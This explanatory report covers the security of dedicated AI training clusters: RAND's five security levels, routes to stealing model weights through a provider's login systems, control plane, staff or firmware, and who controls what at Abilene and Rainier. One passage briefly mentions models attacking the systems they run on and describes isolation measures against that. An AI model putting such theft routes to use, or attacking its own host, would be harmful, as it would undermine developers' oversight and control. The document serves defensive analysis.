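# Security of dedicated computing clusters built for frontier AI developers

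## Dedicated clusters and the five security levels

A dedicated cluster is a large group of AI chips that a company builds or reserves for a single customer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rent these clusters because a large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and most developers do not own enough data centers to supply them. The supplier is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The developer's most valuable files are then stored on machines that another company bought, installed and operates, so the security of those files depends on both companies.

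Microsoft built an early cluster of this kind. In May 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, hosted in its Azure cloud and built only for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft has since built larger systems for OpenAI.

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Project Rainier cluster. Amazon says the cluster has nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips, spread across several US data centers, including one in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon doesn't say that Anthropic is the only customer, but it describes no other.

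At Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI uses them. Projects like this involve four roles: the builder constructs the site, the landlord owns the land or building, the operator runs the machines, and the tenant uses the computing power. One company may hold several of these roles.

### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the policy research organization RAND, singles out weights because they condense all the data, algorithms and computing that went into the model. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, according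 to the report, needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as a deployable capability that needs no further research. The thief can also retrain the model. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. Weights lose value as newer models overtake them. Training methods last longer because a rival with enough chips can apply them to model after model, so Brass-Gershovich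 and colleagues rate some of them above any single set of weights. But methods leak through conversations and documents as well as through computers, so the security of a cluster most directly protects weights.

Copies of a model's weights exist in many places. During training, the cluster spreads the weights across the memory of thousands of chips, continually updates them, and saves snapshots, called checkpoints, to storage. Once the model is in use, every group of chips that answers requests needs its own copy. RAND distinguished five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, public use through an online interface, and installations run by other organizations on their own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart added that some researchers' laptops still held weights, though she expected developers to phase this out.

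Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit but not in use, because a chip has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing tries to close that gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. The developer releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking this statement.

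### How a dedicated cluster differs from other arrangements

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who else is on them or near them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | The cloud company | Several customers' virtual machines run on one physical server |
| Rented bare-metal server | The cloud company | One customer has the whole server for now; others use its neighbors, and someone else rents it next |
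| Colocation | The customer | Other firms keep their own machines in the same building, where the landlord supplies space, power and cooling |
| Dedicated cluster | Usually the provider | One customer has the whole group of machines, sometimes a whole campus |
| Developer's own data center | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer lets them in |

In practice, dedicated clusters overlap with bare-metal rental and colocation. A dedicated cluster may consist of bare-metal servers, and the cloud company that runs it may itself rent the building. It differs from colocation because the tenant usually owns none of the hardware, and from bare-metal rental because the tenant has exclusive use of the whole cluster, not just individual servers.

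In an ordinary cloud service, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the internal network and the software that divides servers into virtual machines. The customer secures its own operating systems, applications, user accounts, encryption settings and data. Cloud companies call this the shared responsibility model. A dedicated cluster starts from the same split, but the contract can change who secures what.

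Wherever the line between provider and customer falls, the provider normally keeps the control plane, the management systems that start, stop, update and allocate machines. This may give it operator access, meaning any way for its staff or systems to read or change what the customer's machines hold. Amazon, the provider at Project Rainier, has especially broad reach because it designs the chips, servers and data centers, as well as the software that runs on them. Security specialists define an insider as someone whose position gives them access that an outsider lacks, but they disagree about whether a provider's staff count.

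### RAND's scale

Most discussion of how well developers protect model weights uses the scale from the 2024 RAND report, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). The report defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. It sorts attackers into five categories, described by the people, time, money and prior access they have.

| Level | Attacker | Rough ceiling on the attacker's operation |
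|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with legal cover and state infrastructure |
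| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

The same government can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. A claim that a cluster is "secure against states" therefore means little unless it specifies how much the state wants what is inside. The definitions are also more tentative at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of that kind, than at SL1 through SL4, where a system "can likely thwart" its attacker.

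To decide what each level needs, the RAND team listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to get at weights or to move closer to them. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
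- unusual routes to data or networks, such as reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a spy as a job candidate

Experts then helped the team score how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with SL1 defenses, and success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. For example, bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for crime syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for all non-state attackers, 3 for standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority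 ones.

A defense against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. A company worried only about criminals can therefore ignore eight vectors that a company worried about states has to defend against. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security still needs protection against bribed technicians.

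### What the upper levels demand

RAND counted the guards and access rules at standard cloud data centers as sufficient physical security for SL1 and SL2, the two lowest levels. From SL3 upward, the building and the neighbors also matter.

At SL3, machines that hold weights must not be shared with other organizations, and a cloud network that stores weights should be reserved for sensitive data. The report's example is Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard cloud. Every path from a public space to the machines needs two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. The guards must come from the developer or a high-end security firm rather than the building's owner, which is awkward for a developer that rents its space. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material needs security as strong as the developer's.

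SL3 also restricts the developer's own employees. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that researchers should work through interfaces that make copying hard. One proposed design relies on the size of frontier models, which is one of the defender's few natural advantages. It lets a researcher run any code next to the weights but sends results back at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take roughly 285 years to leak. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, and a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

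At SL4, hardware enforces the speed limit, which now covers every continuous connection out of the protected area. The suggested limit on data leaving through all of them is 5 percent of the weights' size per year. The developer adds confidential computing that resists physical tampering and runs only software audited in advance. Neither one person nor two together can reach the machines without further approval, and third parties can never access the weights or the protected area. The developer's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet the isolation rules, "though it may be achievable through a more boutique service." A cluster built for one customer is the obvious candidate for such a service.

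At SL5, the weights are kept either on a network with no outside connection or in purpose-built tamperproof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. A later draft standard for SL5 uses the term "weight enclave" for the isolated part of a network where systems have direct access to protected weights. Armed guards watch the site, nobody touches the system alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. Hardware comes only from the developer or from suppliers vetted and recommended by a highly reliable source, such as the national security community.

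In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being, and Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take about five years. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. The design is for running finished models and requires fixed software, limited connectivity and tightly restricted physical access. The report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints limit its general use.

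### How much of the scale is judgment

The RAND framework is on its firmest ground in showing that the attacks are real, since the team looked for real cases of each attack vector and found them for the large majority. The scores and the contents of each level are based on interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, as well as workshops and rounds of comment. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores reflect what the team called the "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average, and the team discarded expert views that contradicted known cases. RAND states that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

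The experts agreed strongly about the bottom of the scale but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to weights must drop to the low tens, and whether limits on output speed work at all. Opinions varied most on physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and unusual routes into networks. A developer takes on these risks when someone else builds and runs its cluster, so a tenant would most like to rely on the scale for the risks it is least certain about.

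The report calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where a layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. More layers make sense against better attackers, who can exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about. But these figures look like rules of thumb, since the report does not show why the number of layers should double at each level.

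The errors could go in either direction, but the team had reason to worry about underestimating attackers, because national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Where developers stand

No one has published an audit that places a leading developer on the scale. What exists is a handful of informed guesses.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent steps that frontier developers had not yet fully taken, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running insider threat programs. Several of these are SL2 or SL3 measures, which suggests that developers fell short of SL3 at the time.

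A year later Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She noted that the companies do not publish this information. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentator guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and found Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2 credible even though the company gave no justification.

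The most recent estimate is also the highest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, rates the security of frontier developers as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress toward another, limiting outgoing data. Anthropic enforces that limit in its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The essay gives no method for the overall rating. It also describes an incident that casts some doubt on a comfortable SL3 rating. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is a less serious breach than copying its weights, but the group got in through a third party.

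The dated estimates rise from below SL3 to about SL3 in two years. I would not put much weight on the increase, because different people made the estimates without a common standard. No estimate for a whole company reaches SL4.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current safety policy refers to SL4 in its recommendations for the industry as a whole. For its own internal systems, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The improvements are meant to protect its model weights and training from being compromised.

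## What exclusive use of a cluster protects against

Cloud companies call a cluster "exclusive" or "dedicated" without listing which parts of it they reserve for the customer. A customer can have every chip in a building to itself while the provider manages those chips with the same software, login system and engineers that it uses for everyone else. Such a cluster seems to meet RAND's SL3 rule against keeping weights on machines that other organizations also use, even though its management is shared.

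### The layers of exclusivity

| Layer | Exclusive use means | Other customers can no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Only the tenant's programs run on it | read data left in its memory, or infer data from its timing |
| Server | No other customer's virtual machine runs on it | break out of their own virtual machine into the tenant's |
| Network | The switches and cables carry only the tenant's traffic | probe the tenant's machines from a neighboring one |
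| Building | It houses only the tenant's machines | send their technicians into the same halls |
| Campus | No other firm occupies a building inside the fence | bring staff and vehicles through the same gate |
| Control plane | The management systems serve only this cluster | use a flaw in shared management software to reach the tenant's machines |
| Staff | The provider's technicians and engineers work only on this cluster | trick support staff who also serve the tenant |

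A provider can reserve one layer for a customer and share another. A bare-metal server has exclusive chips but a shared network, and a colocation customer may have its own network but shares the building. On a single-tenant campus, the first five layers may all be exclusive while the provider still runs everything from the control plane it uses for other customers.

Providers have good reasons to share the control plane and the staff. A hyperscaler spreads the cost of writing, testing and patching its management software over all its customers. A private version for one tenant would have fewer engineers maintaining it, so it could be less secure than the shared one.

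A customer with exclusive use of a chip can also be at risk from the chip's previous users. If the provider moves chips between customers, one customer could leave altered firmware (a device's built-in low-level software) on a chip before the next receives it.

### The threats that remain

Exclusive use of a cluster protects against attacks by other customers. In a shared cloud, an attacker can rent machines until the provider happens to place one on the same hardware as the target, and then look for a flaw in the software that separates the two. An attacker cannot rent a machine in an exclusive cluster. Exclusive use also makes monitoring easier because there is no legitimate activity from other customers, so any unfamiliar program or connection is suspicious.

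Exclusive use of a cluster goes a long way toward protecting a developer's weights from other tenants but does nothing to protect them from the provider. OpenAI called for both protections in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). It wrote that someone with access to one tenant's systems must have no way to reach weights stored in another's. It also wanted weights kept out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data-center technicians, and of attackers who steal their credentials or recruit them.

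Several routes to the weights therefore stay open:

- The provider's login service decides who may give orders to the cluster. An attacker who can forge its approval arrives as a legitimate user.
- Whoever controls the provider's management systems may be able to start a machine with altered software, copy a disk or open a network path.
- Technicians replace failed parts and engineers investigate faults. A spy can bribe or impersonate them, whether or not they count as insiders.
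- Chips, switches and cables may come from the same factories that supply shared clusters.
- The provider may send the same software updates to exclusive and shared machines, so one tampered update could reach both.

A tenant can't simply cut these routes. OpenAI acknowledged that managing computing infrastructure requires access to it, and proposed designing the management networks so that attackers have few ways to get in or to carry data out.

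### Microsoft's clusters for OpenAI

The 2020 supercomputer's hardware was exclusive, including more than 285,000 processor cores and the graphics chips. But the machine also had access to Azure's other services, which Microsoft presented as an advantage. Microsoft offered other customers the same kinds of chips and networks, so an attacker could rent similar equipment and study it. Microsoft did not mention security in the announcement.

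OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows more clearly what Microsoft provided and what OpenAI did itself. OpenAI built its research systems on Azure and used Microsoft's login service, Entra ID. It used Kubernetes, a common open-source tool, to assign programs to machines, and added its own access rules. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Programs could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also had an outside security firm try to break in.

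These rules restrict OpenAI's employees and anyone who steals their accounts. OpenAI described no limits on what Microsoft's engineers could access, and a month earlier it had listed protection from the provider among measures that still needed research and investment. Access to the stored weights also relied on Azure's authentication, so a forged Azure approval could have undermined some of the protections OpenAI had added.

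Microsoft's newer Fairwater sites are far larger than the 2020 machine and less exclusive. The site near Atlanta opened in October 2025. The one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, followed in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes the Wisconsin site as one giant computer with a flat network, in which hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips can all exchange data with one another. This suits training, where the chips have to keep sharing results. But if two organizations use the network at once, something other than the physical layout has to keep them apart.

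Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* names OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products as users of these linked sites, so OpenAI shares them with its provider's AI lab, which is also a competitor. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company allocates work dynamically across the sites to keep the chips busy. Microsoft does not explain in these posts whether OpenAI has its own racks or buildings, or how it clears a chip before another group uses it. The posts cover cooling, cabling and power in detail but barely mention security.

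Fairwater's network layer crosses state lines, with dedicated fiber linking the sites so that one training job can span several of them. Because the chips at each site update the same model, information about the changing weights travels over hundreds of miles of cable. Microsoft laid some of that fiber for Fairwater and reused some it had acquired years earlier. The posts do not say whether Microsoft encrypts the traffic between sites. The system also connects to older supercomputers and to the rest of Azure, which has more than 400 data centers. The switches run SONiC, Microsoft's own operating system for network switches, so a flaw or a tampered update in SONiC could affect both Fairwater and ordinary Azure data centers.

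The grounds are not fully exclusive either. The data-center company QTS built the Atlanta site and Microsoft is the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Two more buildings were going up there in May 2026, and Epoch AI did not know who would occupy them. The Wisconsin campus employs about 550 full-time workers, and about 10,000 construction workers helped build it, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Few of these people would have access to weights. But Epoch AI expects work on another ten buildings to continue into 2028, so construction crews will be on the campus while machines are running there.

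Exclusive use of a cluster does not protect a tenant from its own compromised programs, or from a model that attacks the system it runs on. OpenAI describes measures against these threats on its research clusters in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then began requiring stronger isolation for code that models write. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time. It designed its new network controls so that one compromised program cannot, by itself, reach the internet or OpenAI's other internal networks. OpenAI does not say who hosts these clusters, though that makes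 little difference to these threats.

### Project Rainier

Amazon's cluster for Anthropic looks more exclusive than Fairwater, at least in its buildings. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) identified three nearly finished Amazon campuses dedicated solely to Anthropic's training, with a combined capacity of more than 1.3 gigawatts for computing equipment. This is an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction by satellite.

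Amazon groups the Trainium2 chips into UltraServers, each made of four 16-chip servers joined by specialized high-speed links. Half a million chips would fill about 7,800 of these 64-chip units. A separate network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. As at Fairwater, a tenant that wants an exclusive network has to ask about the cables between buildings as well as those inside them.

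Anthropic most likely has Rainier's machines to itself, while Amazon runs them with the systems it uses for the rest of EC2, the service through which any customer can rent virtual computers. Amazon describes Rainier as an "EC2 UltraCluster" and does not say that it has its own control plane or engineers. If Amazon does run Rainier this way, protection from Amazon's own operators would depend on Nitro, the server design that Amazon uses to keep them out of customers' machines, rather than on exclusive use.

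Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called the buildings' design unremarkable and identical to that of Amazon's cloud data centers five years earlier. They were comparing construction and cooling, and a standard building can still have unusually good guards. But if the guards and access rules are also standard, the site would meet RAND's physical security requirements only up to SL2, even with its chips reserved for one developer.

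According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic takes part in all design decisions about Trainium. Few tenants have such a chance to ask for security features in the hardware, and a customer buying a standard chip could not easily do so. The analysts describe Anthropic's influence in terms of performance and cost, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has used it for security.

### When states broke into the provider

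Chinese and Russian hackers each got into Microsoft's systems in 2023, and neither group needed to rent a machine next to its victims.

The Chinese case is better documented because the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated it. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a group known as Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and in more than 500 personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

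The hacking group Storm-0558 attacked Microsoft's login system. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the holder in without asking for a password. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could sign its own tokens. The key should not have worked for business and government accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the mail service accept it for those accounts too. The group could then open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

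Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after a large outage linked to the manual process. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because its staff had built an alert using a log that came only with a premium license. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

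Separate hardware for each victim would not have stopped this attack. The case matters for dedicated clusters because OpenAI's research systems used Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for businesses, in 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the hackers could also have used the key on other applications that accepted tokens signed with it. But the board did not report that they entered Azure's control plane or any customer's cluster, and Microsoft was confident that they had entered only Exchange Online. To get from mailboxes to model weights, they would have needed further steps that nobody has shown to be possible.

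An earlier break-in makes those steps seem more plausible. In 2021 the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the account of an engineer from a newly acquired company. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the hackers had looked specifically for documents about identity and about how Microsoft manages Azure services. A dedicated cluster shares these identity and management systems with other customers.

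The victims also depended on Microsoft to find out what had happened. The Commerce Department could not examine earlier activity in its own mailboxes, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium license. The tenant of a dedicated cluster can record everything its own machines do and still be unable to see inside the provider's login and management systems. Providers also do not always disclose flaws in those systems when customers don't have to do anything to fix them.

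A provider can also make parts of the login system exclusive. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers limit each signing key to one customer, replace keys automatically and often, and check each token against a record of the tokens they issued. It reported that Amazon gives each customer's users their own authentication keys, that Oracle requires a separate key pair for each customer, and that Google relies on recorded tokens as much as possible. With keys like Amazon's or Oracle's, a stolen key gives a thief much less access, although the provider still runs the system that checks the keys. The Board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that other providers had controls Microsoft lacked, so the case is stronger evidence about Microsoft than about Amazon, Google or Oracle.

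The Russian intrusion started in late November 2023 with a much cruder method. Microsoft (2024) found that a state-sponsored group it calls Midnight Blizzard had tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying, and got into an old account in a test system. The account's permissions let the group read the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff. In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, source code or AI systems.

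Part of that statement was out of date by March. Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The email also contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the hackers were trying to use them. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to evict the group. Microsoft said it had found no sign that the hackers had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts, but this time it did not mention AI systems.

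Neither statement connects the hackers to OpenAI's clusters, but both are useful to a tenant as evidence about the provider's office systems. Two companies that build a cluster together exchange designs, fault reports and perhaps credentials, and exclusive hardware doesn't protect that correspondence. The hackers also got in with a password spray, which many amateurs can run, though few of them could turn one test account into months of access.

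### When the weights leave the cluster

Exclusive use of a training cluster protects a model's weights only while they stay there. A developer might train a model in a cluster that is exclusive at every layer, then serve it to the public from 30 ordinary cloud regions, each a group of data centers in one area. If each region runs 100 groups of chips that answer requests, and each group holds a copy of the weights, there are 3,000 working copies outside the cluster, and a thief needs to steal only one of them.

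Suppose also that the training cluster has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing the weights. The risk from the regions depends on how secure each one is and whether they fail separately or together. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Chance of theft at one region, per year | If the regions fail separately | If one fault opens all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 14 percent | 0.5 percent |
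| 0.05 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.05 percent |

A cloud's regions have different buildings and technicians, so a thief who relies on break-ins or bribery has to start again in each region. But the regions largely share login and management systems, so one forged login or one flaw in the control plane could open them all. Breaches of different regions are therefore neither fully independent nor certain to occur together.

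In three of the four cases, the regions pose a bigger risk than the training cluster, and in the worst case that risk is about 140 times as large. Making the cluster perfectly secure in the worst case would lower the total risk only from 14.05 to 13.96 percent. The cluster is the bigger risk only if each region is safer than the cluster and the regions also fail together. A region could well be safer, because it can run fixed software on a finished model, while a training cluster has to let researchers run new code every day.

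Developers do spread their models in this way. Amazon says Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, about twice the number it gives for Rainier. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed in 2025 that Google's cloud handled most of the work of answering Claude's users. According to a case summary published by the software company ZenML, ChatGPT runs partly on chips in Google's cloud, while the Kubernetes systems that direct those chips stay with OpenAI's main cloud provider. If that is right, someone who took over those systems at the main provider could control machines in Google's buildings.

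Training on an exclusive cluster still protects a model before its release, when no copies need to exist elsewhere and rivals have had the least time to catch up. It also protects models the developer never releases. OpenAI ranked unreleased weights as the most important asset to protect in its research systems.

After release, the developer can serve the model from fewer and more exclusive sites, with some loss of speed and capacity. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding can keep its keys offline, but the developer cannot do the same with weights because they are useful only while they run. OpenAI suggested using confidential computing to tie weights to particular chips, so that a copy stolen from storage would be useless on any other machine. In 2024 the company considered the technology immature and expected it to have flaws.

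## Who builds, owns, runs and uses a Stargate site

The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, involves Lancium, which owns the land, as well as Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. Each company has access to a different part of the site and brings its own contractors. OpenAI has to know who can access which parts before it can judge how secure its model weights are there.

### What each role can reach

The builder has the freest access, but only during construction. Until the walls are closed up, its crews can reach every cable duct, lock and camera, and a spy among them could hide a device where nobody is likely to look again. The builder also installs the computers that control doors, cooling and power, so it knows their layout and initial passwords. An empty building has no model weights to steal, but on a campus that opens in stages, as at Fairwater, crews work beside running machines.

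Leases commonly let a landlord enter for repairs and emergencies, and the landlord may also control infrastructure shared by several buildings, such as roads, gates and a substation. The landlord normally has no account on the servers. A dishonest landlord could let a thief into the building, but the thief would still have to extract the model weights from the machines.

The operator has more access than any other party. Its technicians open servers and replace drives and cables, and its engineers run the control plane. An attacker who recruits the right operator staff may therefore not need help from anyone else.

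The tenant uses its machines over the network, and its staff can enter the building only as far as the contract allows. Although the tenant has the most to lose, it has the least control over who can physically access the hardware.

Investors and lenders can own much of a building without having access to it. They matter to security mainly when the owner stops paying its debts. A lender can then usually replace the owner, and the tenant may get a landlord it has never vetted.

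### Abilene from the ground up

Lancium, a former crypto-mining company, leases the site to Crusoe, according to *Building OpenAI’s Stargate* (2025), a feature in the data-center trade magazine DCD. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* describes a ground lease on 900 acres, which lets Crusoe build on land it does not own. Lancium also provides the site's power infrastructure.

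Crusoe develops the buildings through a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a firm founded in 2024 by data-center veterans. The project has about $15 billion in debt and equity, mostly from two JPMorgan loans. Primary put in comparatively little money and mainly brought the other parties together. According to Bisnow, Blue Owl and Primary both work in finance, so they probably have little or no presence at the site.

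Crusoe had never built anything close to this size. In *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center*, Ghaffary, Ford and Chang described thousands of people working there day and night in 2025. Crusoe flew in workers from all over the country because Abilene did not have enough. It hired the construction company DPR, and subcontractors such as Rosendin also work on the site. A workforce that large is hard to vet, especially when the builder is rushing to finish.

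Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years. It fills the buildings with servers and most likely owns the chips. DCD cited a Financial Times report that Oracle was in talks to spend up to $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which it would then lease to OpenAI. The manufacturer Foxconn handles the server racks.

Oracle also hires the people who run the site. DCD reported that in early 2025 it was advertising for a physical security manager, three site leads and at least 35 technicians at Abilene. Two months before the Stargate announcement, Oracle had already advertised for a security systems manager to build a service team on site (*Security Manager, Data Center Physical Security Systems*, 2024). Oracle apparently planned to handle physical security itself, whoever the final customer was.

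OpenAI is the end user. It is also responsible for operations at Stargate LLC, the joint company it set up with Oracle and SoftBank, but that means the operations of the business. At Abilene, Oracle is the operator in the sense that matters for the security of model weights.

When Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Oracle planned to lease capacity to Microsoft, which would have passed it on to OpenAI. DCD understood that Stargate removed Microsoft as the intermediary. If Microsoft had also managed the machines, OpenAI would have had to trust two providers' staff and management systems instead of one.

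### Who does which job

Oracle's job ads are the best public evidence of who does the security work at Abilene. They show what Oracle wants its staff to do, but not how well those staff do it or whether OpenAI also has people doing the same work there.

Oracle directs the guards but doesn't employ all of them. Its job ad *Director, Hyperscale Data Center Security Operations* (2026) describes a director who manages the guard force and works with outside security firms to recruit, select and train guards. Another ad, *Security Manager, Data Center Security Operations*, describes a manager who works at Abilene five days a week, oversees contracted guards and has no direct reports. This arrangement could meet RAND's SL3 rule on guards if the firms are good enough, but the ads don't name the firms.

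Oracle also handles the electronic side of physical security. Oracle's *Director, Hyperscale Data Center Security Systems* makes the director responsible for badges, cameras, intrusion alarms, biometric readers and keys, and for connecting these systems to the software that manages employees' logins. With that connection, Oracle can cancel a departing employee's badge and account at the same time. But an attacker who took over the login system might be able to approve a badge for an accomplice, who could then enter the site.

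In the table below, "documented" means a company's ad or statement, or a news report, assigns the duty to that company. "Inferred" means the assignment follows from who owns the machines or how cloud companies usually divide the work.

| Duty | Likely holder at Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Crusoe installs fences and gates; Oracle directs guards at the working data centers | Inferred for Crusoe, documented for Oracle |
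| Badges and cameras | Oracle, using some contracted staff | Documented |
| Vetting of construction workers | Crusoe, DPR and their subcontractors | Inferred |
| Building controls | Oracle | Documented |
| Power and cooling | Oracle inside the buildings, Crusoe at the gas plant, Lancium for the site's electrical infrastructure | Documented |
| Firmware | Oracle, with updates from Nvidia and the server makers | Inferred |
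| Network | Oracle installs and repairs the equipment; OpenAI decides what its own programs may connect to | Documented for the equipment, inferred for the rules |
| Host software, which runs directly on each server | Oracle, or OpenAI if it rents bare-metal servers | Inferred |
| Encryption keys | OpenAI for its weights, Oracle for any encryption it supplies by default | Inferred |
| Disposal of drives | Oracle | Documented for removing servers, inferred for wiping or destroying drives |
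| Monitoring | Oracle for the site and its own systems, OpenAI for its programs and accounts | Documented for the site, inferred for the rest |
| Incident response | Oracle for break-ins and equipment, OpenAI for its models and accounts | Documented for Oracle, inferred for OpenAI |

The documented duties mostly concern doors, guards and machinery. There is least evidence about who is responsible for firmware, host software and encryption keys, which most directly affect whether Oracle's staff could read the weights.

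Who runs the host software depends on whether OpenAI rents virtual machines or bare-metal servers. With virtual machines, Oracle's software runs underneath OpenAI's operating system and could in principle read its data. With bare-metal servers, OpenAI's operating system runs directly on the hardware, but Oracle still handles the machine before OpenAI gets it and after OpenAI returns it. Oracle expects its Abilene technicians to install, connect and power up the racks, then hand the servers to its provisioning teams, and the firmware is in place before OpenAI runs its first program.

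Encryption keys have a similar limit. If OpenAI alone holds the key to its stored weights, a technician who takes a drive can't read them. But whoever controls the host software may be able to copy the key or the weights while they are in use, so holding the key protects OpenAI much less if Oracle controls that software.

Three companies share responsibility for the power supply. Crusoe's *Operations & Maintenance Technician I* (2026), a job ad that lists Abilene among its locations, describes Crusoe staff running turbines and generators, while Oracle advertises for its own electrical managers inside the data centers. A saboteur at any of the three companies could interrupt training, but stealing model weights would be harder because a power engineer has no reason to log in to a server.

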